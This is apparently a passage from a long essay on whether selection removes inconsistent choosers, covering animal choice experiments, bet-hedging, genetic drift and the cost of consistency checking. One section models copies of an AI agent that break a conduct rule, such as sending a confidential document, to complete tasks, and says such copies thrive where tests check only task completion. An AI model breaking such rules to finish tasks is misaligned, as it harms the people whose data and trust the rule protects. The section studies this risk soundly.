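The result changes if each type makes things worse for the other. With *b* = −1, *d* = −0.6 and an extra cost of 0.4 for the boundedly rational traders, *x*\* is again 37.5 per cent, but it is now a tipping point. Rational traders take over the market if their initial share is above it and disappear if their initial share is below it. Zhang thinks this could happen if many traders used similar data and models and so reacted in the same way at once.

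The model shows that coexistence is possible, but Zhang chose the numbers for illustration and has not yet compared the model with data on real investors. The model also has no prices, so Zhang assumes the benefit that careless traders get from careful ones rather than explaining it. Accurate prices do protect people who buy without thinking, much as competition between sellers protected Laibson's apple buyer. But for both kinds of trader to coexist, that protection would have to make up for everything careless traders lose to careful ones, and Zhang does not establish that it does.

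## Inconsistent choice in animals

Biologists have tested how consistently animals choose. If violating a logical constraint on preferences did much harm, natural selection should have made such violations rare in choices of food and mates, because those choices affect survival and reproduction.

### Three tests of consistency

Animals seldom choose the same option every time, so in these experiments "prefers" usually means "chooses more often". Transitivity rules out cycles of such preferences.

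With three options, an animal that chose at random would pass this test three times in four, because only two of the eight possible patterns of preference across the three pairs are cycles. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* reports that 36 of 40 female fish ranked three males without a cycle, compared with the 30 that random choice would produce on average.

Two other tests add a third option, C, to a choice between A and B. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that the ratio of choices of A to choices of B stays the same when C is added. *Regularity* is weaker, and requires only that adding C does not increase the share of choices for either A or B. The last row of this table uses an example from *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* (Rivalan, Winter and Nachev, 2017).

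| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only A and B available | 60% | 40% | – |
| C added, both principles hold | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| C added, only independence fails | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| C added, both fail | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Animals can fail one test of consistent choice and pass the others. Bateson (2002) found no violation of transitivity or regularity in starlings, but their preference for their favourite option over their second favourite became stronger when a third option was present.

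### Worms, slime moulds, flies and monkeys

Some of the clearest violations come from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, placed worms in the middle of a dish and counted how many went to each of several attractive smells. Given isoamyl alcohol, diacetyl and a plain liquid, about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl. When a third smell, trimethylthiazole, replaced the plain liquid, the ratio reversed, though only about one worm in ten went to the new smell. Adding trimethylthiazole to the original pair also raised diacetyl's share to more than half, so the worms violated regularity as well as independence.

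When offered two odors at a time, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can produce such a cycle even if each member is consistent, like the company board that votes on three plans. Iwanir and colleagues therefore retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most chose diacetyl the second time, so differences between individuals did not explain the cycle.

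A single type of neuron that responds to both smells seems to be the cause. A background of diacetyl made the worms avoid trimethylthiazole, which normally attracts them, but a background of trimethylthiazole did not change their attraction to diacetyl. Mutants without a working diacetyl receptor kept approaching trimethylthiazole whether or not diacetyl was present. Rivals without this source of inconsistency therefore exist, as premise 3 requires, but they would presumably lose more than they gained, because they lack a working receptor for a smell that can lead worms to food.

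Such cycles were also rare. Iwanir and colleagues could reliably classify 243 sets of three different attractants, and only 3 per cent of these produced a cycle. The concentrations may not have been typical of the worms' habitat, and *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the same species chooses between actual foods as if it were maximising utility. The cycles may therefore do worms little harm in the wild.

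Even an organism without neurons can fail the test of independence. In 2011 Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell, foods that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which it avoids. Its preferences were transitive. But when they added a food worse than the other two, starved slime moulds chose the best one much more often than before, as Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational* describes. By contrast, *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that colonies of house-hunting ants can satisfy independence, at least in some situations.

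Whether animals choose consistently seems to depend largely on how many ways the options differ. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, slime moulds consistently choose the better of two options that differ in only one respect, such as calories or temperature. Rivalan and colleagues gave mice a choice of water dispensers that differed either in the size of the drink or in how often they delivered one, but not in both. The mice passed all three tests. Rivalan and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had found a violation when the options differed in a single respect.

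Potential mates differ in many respects, yet fruit flies seem to rank them consistently. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) gave males a choice between females from two of ten inbred lines at a time, covering all 45 pairs. The males' choices scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means no cycles among any three lines. Males of an unrelated strain scored 0.99. Each male chose only once, so the result describes populations, but the two strains agreed so well that individual males probably have similar rankings.

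Arbuthnott and colleagues also found that males tended to mate with the females that produced more offspring, but only after they excluded one very fertile but unattractive line. When they corrected for how willing the females were to mate, the choices remained transitive, but the link with offspring disappeared. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the flies choose consistently than that consistency helps them reproduce.

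An animal's choices can be transitive and still not favour the larger meal. D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025), in *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, gave twelve monkeys a choice between a favourite food alone and the same food with a less preferred one. As a group, the monkeys preferred both foods together. But when they liked the extra food much less and the next choice came after ten seconds, eight of the twelve showed no reliable preference. With a thirty-second gap the number fell to five, and with a better-liked extra food it was one or none. Earlier researchers had suggested that eating the poor food delays the next chance to get the good one, which would explain why the gap matters. Each monkey made only about 60 choices in each condition, so some may have had a preference too weak to detect.

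### When the animal has changed between choices

Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) argue in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that some reported violations in animals are only apparent. They give the example of a woman who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her choices are not inconsistent, because her appetite has changed. Hunger can also differ between animals in an experiment. Unlike people, who can be told what the options are, animals have to learn by trying them, and those that have practised with richer options come to the test better fed.

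Researchers trained starlings on two options. One gave more food after a longer wait, and the other gave less food sooner. Each bird also practised with a third option, a *decoy*, which gave less food for the time spent waiting than either of the first two. There were two decoys, and one provided more food overall than the other.

When Schuck-Paim and colleagues did not correct for this difference in food intake, the birds tended to prefer the larger, later meal more strongly after training with the poorer decoy. When they gave extra food to make up the difference, the effect disappeared. In a separate experiment without decoys, varying only how much the birds ate was enough to shift their preferences. The two decoy groups had only six birds each, and the shift in the first group narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the experiment without decoys gave a clearer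 result, and together the experiments are good evidence that hunger, not the decoy itself, changed what the starlings chose.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that the same thing could have happened in an earlier study of grey jays, which store food. Jays that had collected about 25 raisins went deep into a tube for a larger reward more readily than jays that had collected about 62. The researcher interpreted this as a violation of independence, but the birds with smaller stores may have had more reason to take a risk.

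Hunger can also affect how consistent an animal's choices are. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes a monkey whose choices between foods were cyclic when it was full. If animals are inconsistent mainly when they need food least, their inconsistency does them less harm.

Changes of state, such as hunger, cannot explain every inconsistent choice, as Schuck-Paim and colleagues acknowledge. The slime moulds that violated independence were starving. The worms were genetically identical, had all gone without food for about an hour, and ate nothing during the test, so the third smell is unlikely to have changed their hunger.

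### Rules that misfire in the laboratory

Other animals make poor choices even when their state is the same. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) gave starlings a choice between an option that produced food 20 per cent of the time and one that produced it 50 per cent of the time. Both involved a ten-second wait, but only the first gave an immediate signal showing whether food was coming. The starlings preferred the first option, although they could do nothing with the information.

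The starlings chose the first option 99.9 per cent of the time. They still preferred it when its chance of food fell to 10 per cent, although this meant giving up 80 per cent of the food they could have had. At 5 per cent their choices varied more, and at zero they switched to the other option. When they could choose between the signals directly, they preferred a sure sign of food to an uncertain one, so they had not misunderstood the signals.

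Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this preference by pointing out that a predator can give up a chase as soon as it learns that its prey will escape. Suppose every completed chase takes ten seconds. If the predator catches one kind of prey one time in five, but can tell immediately when it will escape, it spends only ten seconds chasing for each meal. If it catches another kind half the time, but only finds out at the end of the chase, it spends twenty. A rule that ignores time spent waiting for a known failure would therefore favour the first kind of prey. The rule works badly in the laboratory because the starling has to wait even when it knows no food is coming. As this explanation predicts, the preference disappeared when the signal came just before the food was due.

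But the rule is not always best in the wild either. If finding each prey takes *s* seconds, a meal takes 5*s* + 10 seconds with the first kind of prey and 2*s* + 20 with the second, not counting eating time. The first is better only if *s* is less than about 3.3 seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that animals leave search time out of such comparisons. Latty gives a possible reason in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014). She says foraging animals rarely see all their options together, so they may have evolved to decide whether to take an item or keep looking, rather than which of two items to take.

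Some decision rules that lead to inconsistent choices may be useful because brains are unreliable. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues found that people who compare options over time tend to discard information about whichever looks worse at the moment. This can make their choices intransitive, but it also makes them more accurate when the decision process contains random noise. A perfectly consistent rule might do better in a brain without noise, but natural selection acts on brains that have it.

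A starling that always takes the option with early news about whether food is coming chooses consistently but gets less food. Rivalan and colleagues distinguish *economic rationality*, which requires consistent choices, from *biological rationality*, which requires choices that maximise reproductive fitness. The starlings' preference is compatible with economic rationality but, at least in the laboratory, fails the test of biological rationality.

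### When the best policy goes round in a circle

Natural selection can also favour inconsistent choices. In 2007 Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer published a model in which an animal maximises its fitness and still chooses intransitively. In their model, the options an animal has now also affect what it can expect later. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, showed that an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can violate both transitivity and independence. This can happen because a food that is present now may soon disappear, or a better one may soon return.

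A simple example shows how disappearing food can have this effect. Suppose an animal usually gathers half a unit of energy a minute, but occasionally finds two of the following foods together. For every minute it spends eating one of them, it misses the half unit it would have gathered elsewhere.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes until it disappears | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
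| A | 10 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |

We can work out the best choice for each pair:

- **A and B.** Whichever food the animal eats first, the other will be gone when it finishes. A gains it 7 and B gains it 5, so it should choose A.
- **B and C.** Again it can eat only one. It should choose B, which gains it 5, over C, which gains it 3.5.
- **A and C.** If it eats A first, C disappears and it gains 7. If it eats C first, it finishes after three minutes and A is still there, so it gains 3.5 + 7 = 10.5. It should choose C.

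The best policy is therefore to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. An animal that ranked the foods in a fixed order and always started with the higher-ranked one would get less to eat. For example, if it chose A over C, it would lose 3.5 units each time it found that pair.

The same policy violates independence and regularity. When only B and C are present, the animal always starts with B. If we add A, it should start with C and then eat A, which raises C's share of first choices from zero to 100 per cent.

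Nobody could use this cycle as a money pump. The animal prefers C to A only when it can have A afterwards, so it would refuse to trade A for C.

### Does redescribing the options empty the axiom?

The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News that there was "nothing anomalous or even surprising" in McNamara and colleagues' results, because the animal really has more than three options. In the example, "C" can mean C alone or C followed by A. If we count these separately, the animal's ranking is:

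C followed by A (10.5), A alone (7), B alone (5), C alone (3.5).

This is a transitive order, and every choice in the example follows it. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* similarly points out that preferring A to B when more B will probably be available later does not commit anyone to preferring A to B in all circumstances.

Martens and Huneman (2017) also defend the axioms in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*. They argue that in supposed cases of selection for irrational choice, either no axiom is really violated or the situation has no adaptive solution.

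But if we may always describe the options more finely, no animal can violate transitivity. The worms' cycle would disappear if we counted "trimethylthiazole when diacetyl is nearby" and "trimethylthiazole when isoamyl alcohol is nearby" as different options. Doing this for all three smells would give six options in three separate pairs. Transitivity applies only when the same option appears in more than one pair, so no choice the worms made could violate it. Similarly, Shah's twitching creature counts as coherent because an observer can invent a utility function that fits whatever it does.

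The philosopher John Broome discussed this problem for people in 1991. He proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. For animals, the natural equivalent is to treat two options as different only if the difference affects fitness.

Experimenters can test a redescription of this kind. If the animal in the example chooses C because A will still be there, it should go back to choosing A once it learns that A disappears as soon as it touches C. Schuck-Paim and colleagues ran a similar test on their starlings. They proposed that food for a hungry bird and food for a well-fed one are different options, removed the difference in hunger, and found that the inconsistency disappeared. Nobody seems to have shown that trimethylthiazole is worth less to a worm when diacetyl is nearby, though it could be if the two smells together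 signalled something different about food than either does alone. Without such evidence, redescribing the worms' options doesn't explain their inconsistency.

Under Broome's restriction, transitivity still rules out some behaviour, but it no longer applies to options as an observer would first describe them. *Rational choice*, a philosophical paper, reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to fitness. It defines choices as rational if any sequence of them ends in an outcome that the chooser would also have picked directly from all the possible outcomes. This definition places weak constraints on choice, but it does not require that something chosen from a large set also be chosen from every smaller set that contains it. The animal in the example violates this condition, since it starts with C when all three foods are present but not when A is missing. It still satisfies the paper's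 definition, because it ends up with C followed by A, the best outcome available.

The argument that selection eliminates inconsistent agents therefore depends on how their options are described. If they are described narrowly, as A, B and C, premise 2 is sometimes false, because an inconsistent animal can eat more than its consistent rivals. If the descriptions include everything that affects fitness, an animal that maximises expected fitness must be transitive, because expected fitness is a number and numbers are ordered. But selection then favours transitivity only as a by-product of favouring better choices.

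## Populations that last because their members differ

When a single event affects a whole population, the type with the most expected offspring may not be the one that lasts. In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) built a simple model in which the choice most likely to succeed for each individual eventually wipes out that individual's lineage.

### Valley or plateau

An example from *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) illustrates the model. Animals nest once in their lives, either in a valley or on a plateau. In a sunny season, each valley nest produces three offspring, but the plateau is too hot and dry for any to survive. In a rainy season, the valley floods and drowns all the young there, while each plateau nest produces three.

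Suppose 80 per cent of seasons are sunny and all the animals share the same weather. An animal that nests in the valley has an 80 per cent chance of leaving offspring, and one that nests on the plateau has a 20 per cent chance. But a lineage whose members all nest in the valley dies out in the first rainy season, which is on average the fifth season.

A lineage can avoid this if some of its members nest in each place. Offspring must not simply copy their parent's site, since the valley nesters would then be a separate lineage that the first rain destroyed. In the model, each animal inherits a probability *q* of choosing the valley, so in a large lineage a share *q* of the members nest there. The lineage multiplies by 3*q* in a sunny season and by 3(1 − *q*) in a rainy one. Its long-run growth rate, the average logarithm of these factors, is

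ln 3 + 0.8 ln *q* + 0.2 ln(1 − *q*).

This is highest where its slope, 0.8/*q* − 0.2/(1 − *q*), is zero, at *q* = 0.8. The best lineage therefore sends 80 per cent of its members to the valley, the same as the share of sunny seasons. Choosing each option as often as it succeeds is called *probability matching*.

| Share nesting in the valley | Chance that a member succeeds | Typical growth factor per season |
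| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.82 |
| 95% | 77% | 1.58 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 1.18 |
| 100% | 80% | extinction |

Members of the matching lineage succeed 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Members of a lineage with 95 per cent in the valley would succeed 77 per cent of the time, but its growth rate would be lower by about 0.14 a season, so it would halve relative to the matching lineage every five seasons. The matching lineage divides its members between nest sites as Anna divided her money between rain and no rain, and any other lineage's growth rate falls short by the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that measured Ben's losses.

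Averages are as misleading here as they were for the reckless investors. After ten seasons, the all-valley lineage has an expected size about five times that of the matching lineage, but only an 11 per cent chance of having survived.

Brennan and Lo's simulation, in which 75 per cent of seasons were sunny, shows how long a type whose members all behave alike can thrive before it dies out. Each type started with ten animals. After thirteen generations, the type that sent all its members to the valley had nearly 16 million, while the type that sent 75 per cent there had about 31,000. It rained in the fourteenth generation, and the all-valley type died out. By the twenty-fifth, the 75 per cent type had 174 million members. A type that sent only 20 per cent to the valley had also died out by then, because it had become so small that all its members could end up in the wrong place by chance.

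### Whether the luck is shared

If every nest had its own weather, a large lineage would multiply by 3 × (0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*)) in every season. This is highest, at 2.4, when *q* = 1, so the lineage that always chose the valley would outgrow the others. No flood could destroy it, because about 80 per cent of its nests would succeed every season. Selection would then favour the choice that is best for the individual.

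Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, work out cases in between. If all nests have the same weather in half of the seasons and separate weather in the rest, the best proportion of animals nesting in the valley is 88 per cent. If they have the same weather in only one season in ten, it is 97 per cent. The result also depends on flooded nests producing no offspring. If flooded valley nests still produced a tenth as many offspring as successful ones, the best proportion would be 89 per cent. If they produced a fifth as many or more, every animal should nest in the valley. Exact matching therefore requires rather special conditions, though some mixing is best in a wider range of cases.

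Psychologists often find probability matching in the laboratory. People guessing the tosses of a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time tend to guess heads about 80 per cent of the time, which makes them right 68 per cent of the time. Always guessing heads would make them right 80 per cent of the time. Brennan and Lo cite similar findings in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates, and suggest that the behaviour is ancient. Experiments do not always find it, which they explain by differences in what each choice yields.

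This explanation seems weaker than the model itself. In the model, an animal makes one choice in its life, and a wrong choice leaves it without offspring. A pigeon that pecks at two keys a hundred times loses a few grains by pecking the wrong one, and in the model, always pecking the better key is best when losses are small. Animals that match in the laboratory could be applying a rule for rare, dangerous choices to trivial ones, but the experiments do not show this.

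### Seeds and herds

Biologists call a lineage's way of spreading its risks *bet-hedging*. A standard example is a desert plant whose seeds do not all sprout in the same year. Suppose half of all years are wet. A seed that sprouts in a wet year produces ten new seeds, one that sprouts in a dry year produces none, and 80 per cent of the seeds that stay in the ground survive until the next year. The lineage dies out in the first dry year if every seed sprouts, and shrinks by a fifth each year if none does. It grows fastest when about 46 per cent of the seeds sprout each year. Their number is then multiplied by 5.0 in a wet year and 0.43 in a dry one, which over the long run is growth by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

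Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, describe herders in the dry north of Kenya. Goat herds grow three times as fast as camel herds, even allowing for droughts, which kill more goats. Yet the herders prefer to keep both, and they sharply increase the proportion of camels once they are rich enough. Households with mixed herds of mostly camels have a nearly 70 per cent chance of lasting in the long term, compared with 0.4 per cent for households that keep only goats.

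The herders show how much hedging can matter when losses compound, but a household owns its whole herd and hedges for its own benefit. The animal on the plateau is less likely to have offspring than its neighbours in the valley, so the hedge protects only its lineage.

### Selection for pessimism

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, found that selection in a fixed environment favours the type with the most expected offspring, which behaves as expected utility theory requires. In a changing environment, the successful type is less averse to risks that affect individuals separately than to risks that affect everyone together. It may even choose a gamble that is plainly worse for the individual.

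Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, explains this with an example of Robson's. In gamble A, a single coin toss decides whether everyone who chose it has nine offspring or everyone has one. In gamble B, each individual tosses its own coin and has 8.5 offspring or one. An individual that cares only about its own offspring should choose A, because it gives the same chance of nine offspring as B gives of 8.5. But a large lineage that chooses A multiplies by nine or by one in each generation, which is typically a factor of √9 = 3 per generation. A large lineage that chooses B multiplies by 4.75 in every generation, so selection favours it.

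The kind of shared risk may also matter. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* distinguishes changes in birth and death rates from disasters that suddenly shrink a population. In its model, the utility that selection favours has a separate term for each kind of risk, and the term for birth and death rates has the ordinary expected-utility form.

Price and Jones also draw a conclusion about how animals should weigh probabilities. Suppose a shared gamble gives everyone either two offspring or four, with equal chances. The average is three, but over two generations a lineage that has four and then two multiplies by eight, while one that always has three multiplies by nine. The gamble is therefore worth only as much as a guaranteed √8, or about 2.83, offspring per generation. An animal that judged gambles by their average would overvalue it. One way to correct this is to give the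 better outcome a weight of 41 per cent instead of 50, since 0.41 × 4 + 0.59 × 2 is about 2.83.

Price and Jones show that the correction always goes in this direction when fluctuations are small. They call it *pessimistic probability weighting*. Economists have used such weights to explain the Allais paradox, in which people violate the independence axiom. If Price and Jones are right, selection could favour minds that violate a logical constraint on preferences.

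However, Okasha points out that when all risk is shared, an animal also chooses correctly if it uses the true probabilities and values offspring by the logarithm of their number, which is ordinary expected utility. He finds that this method fails only when shared and separate risks are mixed. The evidence from people also fits imperfectly, since many experiments find that they are pessimistic over only part of the range of probabilities. Price and Jones reply that such experiments confuse the weight people give to a chance with the value they place on the money.

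### When everyone makes the same good choice

Kuhle (2015) argues in *Darwinian Adverse Selection* that competition can eliminate rational agents because they all take the same risks. For example, passengers choose between a ferry in good repair and one that leaks. All the rational passengers board the ferry in good repair, while irrational passengers board either. The rational passengers usually do better, but if their ferry sinks and the leaking one does not, all the survivors are irrational. If passengers must make such choices repeatedly, this will eventually happen.

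Kuhle finds the same pattern among fund managers whose funds close if a year's return falls below some minimum. Each asset's return is the sum of a market-wide part and an asset-specific part. A rational manager who wants to avoid closure buys a little of every asset, so the asset-specific parts cancel out. All rational managers therefore hold the same portfolio, and one deep enough fall in the market closes all their funds. Irrational managers each put everything into one asset picked at random.

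Suppose the average return is 5 per cent, a fund closes if its return falls below −20 per cent, and the standard deviations are 15 percentage points for the market and 30 for the part of each asset's return that is independent of the market. A rational manager then has a 95 per cent chance of surviving a year, and an irrational one has a 77 per cent chance. But if the market falls by 30 per cent, every rational manager's fund closes, while about 37 per cent of the irrational managers survive because they happened to pick assets that did much better than the market.

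This shows less than it seems to, because Kuhle's model needs infinitely many irrational investors to guarantee that some always survive. Massari and De Long also needed that assumption. With these numbers, a fatal fall happens about once every 21 years, and after 20 years only about six of every 1,000 irrational managers would be left on average. In a real market, both groups would depend on newcomers.

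The rational passengers perish together because they share an aim as well as a way of reasoning. Each wants to survive, and the sound ferry offers each the best chance, so they all board it. If they wanted some of their group to survive whatever happened, they could draw lots and send a few people to the other boat, and they would be reasoning just as well.

### Copies of an AI agent

Copies of a computer program can share a fate even more completely. Brennan and colleagues apply the model to an AI agent that runs as many copies. Each copy must choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct that conflicts with it, for example when somebody asks it to send a confidential document. People keep and copy those whose choice they approve of, and discard the others.

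The same calculation applies as for the nests if people reward completing the task in 80 per cent of generations and following the rule in 20 per cent, and apply the same standard to every copy in a generation. A lineage that always completes the task disappears the first time people reward the rule, but it grows fastest in a test environment that checks only whether the task is done. Where people never reward breaking a rule, the best share of copies that break it is zero, so the model does not imply that every rule should be broken now and then.

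Since designers seldom know these frequencies, Brennan and colleagues consider an agent that learns them by counting, much as Laplace's rule does. Later training can undo what the agent has learned. If people have rewarded the rule 139 times, reversing the agent's usual choice takes about 139 contrary lessons, but after only about 14 there is an even chance that it has broken the rule at least once. Small neural networks that kept training on their whole history behaved similarly, breaking the rule 12 per cent of the time after 21 contrary lessons. Networks that trained only on the newest observation broke it more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four.

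Brennan and colleagues state several limits:

- The result depends on a shared verdict, on discarding every copy that made the wrong choice, and on a very large number of copies. A small lineage can lose every copy by chance.
- The agents cannot ask for clarification, and the model leaves out agents that manipulate the people who judge them.
- Agents learn whatever people reward, whether or not it is right.
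- Nobody has yet shown that language models match probabilities in this way. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment to find out.

Another weakness of the analogy with nests is that a drowned nest leaves nothing behind, while a company that discards a million running copies of a model can start a million more from a stored file. The lineage ends only if people withdraw the model itself, which they may do after one serious violation or not at all.

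### Who is irrational?

If the animals that nest on the plateau want as many offspring as possible, they are choosing badly, because they have a 20 per cent chance of success and could have had an 80 per cent chance. The same is true of anyone who prefers gamble B to gamble A for the sake of their own children. On this view, selection can fill a population with individuals who act against their own interests. Okasha discusses the view under the heading "Evolution of Irrationality?". Brennan and Lo mention that in 1982 Cooper and Kaplan interpreted such behaviour as a form of altruism.

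The other answer treats the lineage as the agent. If its utility is the logarithm of its size, the matching lineage maximises expected utility and satisfies all the axioms. On this view, the members on the plateau are part of the lineage's bet, like the money Anna stakes on no rain, and are not themselves irrational.

Okasha also describes a defence of the individuals that the economist Philip Curry published in 2001, drawing on Grafen's *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*. We divide an animal's number of offspring by the population's average in the same season. Suppose that 80 per cent of the population nests in the valley. In a sunny season the average is 2.4 offspring, so a valley nester's three count as 1.25. In a rainy season the average is 0.6, so a plateau nester's three count as 5. Multiplying by the chance of each season, the valley is worth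 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 and the plateau is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1. An animal that wants the largest expected share of the next generation has no reason to prefer either site, and expected utility theory allows it to choose at random.

Okasha doubts that selection could produce creatures with this aim, because they would have to keep track of everybody else's offspring. But an inherited tendency to nest in the valley four times in five would have the same effect without the animal having to keep track of anything.

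The two answers are compatible because they rest on different measures of success. The plateau nesters do badly by average number of offspring, while the lineage does well by long-run growth. A lineage has no beliefs and makes no choices, so calling it an agent is only a way of describing what selection favours. An animal on the plateau need not contradict itself either, since it could know that the chance of rain is exactly 20 per cent. But a person who guesses tosses of a heads-biased coin for money wants to win, and no lineage benefits from their wrong guesses. If they match probabilities, they win less than they would by always guessing heads.

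Premise 2 therefore needs a qualification. A way of choosing can spread even if it lowers the chances of every individual that has it, as long as it protects the lineage from a disaster that would otherwise strike all its members at once.

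## When an inconsistent agent can survive

An inconsistent agent can survive even when no disaster threatens its whole lineage. Even if its inconsistency does some harm, selection will remove the agent only if rivals without the fault exist (premise 3) and descendants inherit the difference, which must last long enough to matter (premise 4).

### Faults that do too little harm

Which individuals reproduce depends partly on chance, so a gene can become more or less common for reasons unrelated to its effects. Biologists call this *genetic drift*. It is strongest in small populations, just as ten tosses of a coin are more likely than ten thousand to come up 70 per cent heads. The *effective population size*, *N*, is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population in which drift would be as strong as in the real one.

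According to Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, selection cannot eradicate a harmful variant unless its disadvantage exceeds the strength of drift. In species with two copies of each gene, that strength is 1/(2*N*). Suppose a mutation makes its bearers slightly worse at noticing contradictions, and each copy lowers fitness by *s* = 0.0001, or one offspring in 10,000. Motoo Kimura showed in 1962 that the chance of a single new copy eventually spreading to the whole population is about

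(e²ˢ − 1)/(e⁴ᴺˢ − 1).

A harmless mutation has a 1/(2*N*) chance of spreading through a whole population of size *N*. Knudsen and Miyamoto (2005) point out in *Using equilibrium frequencies in models of sequence evolution* that a slightly harmful mutation can also spread, though its chance is lower.

| | *N* = 1,000 | *N* = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength of drift, 1/(2*N*) | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |
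| Disadvantage divided by strength of drift | 0.2 | 200 |
| Chance that a harmless mutation takes over | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Chance that the harmful mutation takes over | 1 in 2,460 | less than 1 in 10¹⁷⁷ |

In the small population, the harmful mutation is about four fifths as likely to take over as a harmless one. In the large population it will never take over, but if it is already common it will disappear slowly. A tenfold decline takes about 23,000 generations, or 575,000 years for humans at 25 years a generation.

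Some real populations are large enough for selection to remove a slight fault, and others are not. *A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* (Lewin and Eyre-Walker, 2026) estimated *N* for 120 species, from 12,500 for the green monkey to 88.3 million for a single-celled *Paramecium*. The median for mammals was 61,000. The estimate for humans is about 20,000, far below the number of people alive, because it reflects a long history of small populations. The threshold for humans is therefore about 1 in 40,000. If 20,000 people with a certain fault would otherwise have had two children each, and the fault reduced that total by less than one child, selection could not remove it.

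Faults that appear late in life are similarly protected from selection. *Longevity and the drift barrier* sets the limit at the age that only one in *N* mature individuals would reach. If half of all adults die each year and *N* is 61,000, selection could not act against a mutation that destroyed an animal's reasoning sixteen years after it matured, because only one adult in 65,536 lives that long.

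Lynch and colleagues think that genetic drift has affected even traits as useful as growth. In their data on nearly 1,000 species, animals and other eukaryotes that feed on organic matter typically have about 40 per cent of the maximum growth rate of those with adults a hundredth of their size. They suggest that larger organisms have smaller populations, so mutations that slow growth slightly can build up in them. But only very small faults can persist through drift, and one that lowered human fitness by 0.1 per cent would be forty times too harmful. Nobody seems to have measured how much inconsistent beliefs or preferences reduce the number of children people have, so we can't say how many of our own inconsistencies are small enough to persist this way.

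### What it takes to check for consistency

Some inconsistencies may persist because removing them would do more harm than leaving them. The most direct way to check a set of beliefs for consistency is a truth table, which has one line for each way of making the basic statements true or false. Two basic statements need four lines, three need eight, and *n* need 2ⁿ.

Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagined a computer that checks each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. In 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it would check fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines. A table for 138 independent statements has 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, so the computer could not finish it. With the current estimate of 13.8 billion years, the limit falls by only one statement, because each extra statement doubles the table. Cherniak guessed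 that a human mind holds about three million items, including words, facts, memories and skills.

Truth tables are a very slow method, so the example exaggerates the difficulty. Modern programs can settle many problems with thousands of statements by ruling out large groups of lines at once, but no known method is fast in every case. The problem is *NP-complete*. This means that we can quickly check whether a given line makes every belief true, and that every other problem whose solutions are quick to check can be quickly translated into this one. A method that was always fast here would therefore be fast for all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of scheduling conference sessions, which involves checking whether requirements are consistent.

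Reasoning with "all" and "some" is harder still. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows from given premises. The perfectly logical agent of philosophical theory would have to do what Church showed to be impossible, and Cherniak was surprised to find no earlier discussion of this.

He concluded that people must rely on "quick-and-dirty" procedures, which are fast but sometimes give wrong answers or none. He also thought that keeping beliefs in compartments, as David Lewis did with his beliefs about the street and the railway, stops errors from spreading. Simon Evnine objects in *The Universality of Logic* that all rational creatures share certain logical abilities, so none of them could find those abilities too difficult. This may limit which creatures we should call rational, but it doesn't imply that the others would die.

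The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. An animal that used more energy to look for contradictions would need more food, and it would benefit only when it removed a contradiction that would have led it to do something harmful.

### When a careless reasoner wins

A reader's comment on *Agency and Coherence*, an online essay about how selection shapes agents, compares two agents that race to the end of a chain of reasoning. The first never makes a mistake and takes one unit of time per step. The second takes 0.99 units per step but makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its steps. The second always finishes first, so it wins if it makes no mistakes. The chance of that is 0.99⁶⁸, or 50.5 per cent, for a chain of 68 steps and just under half for 69, so the faster agent wins more often than it loses in chains of up to 68 steps.

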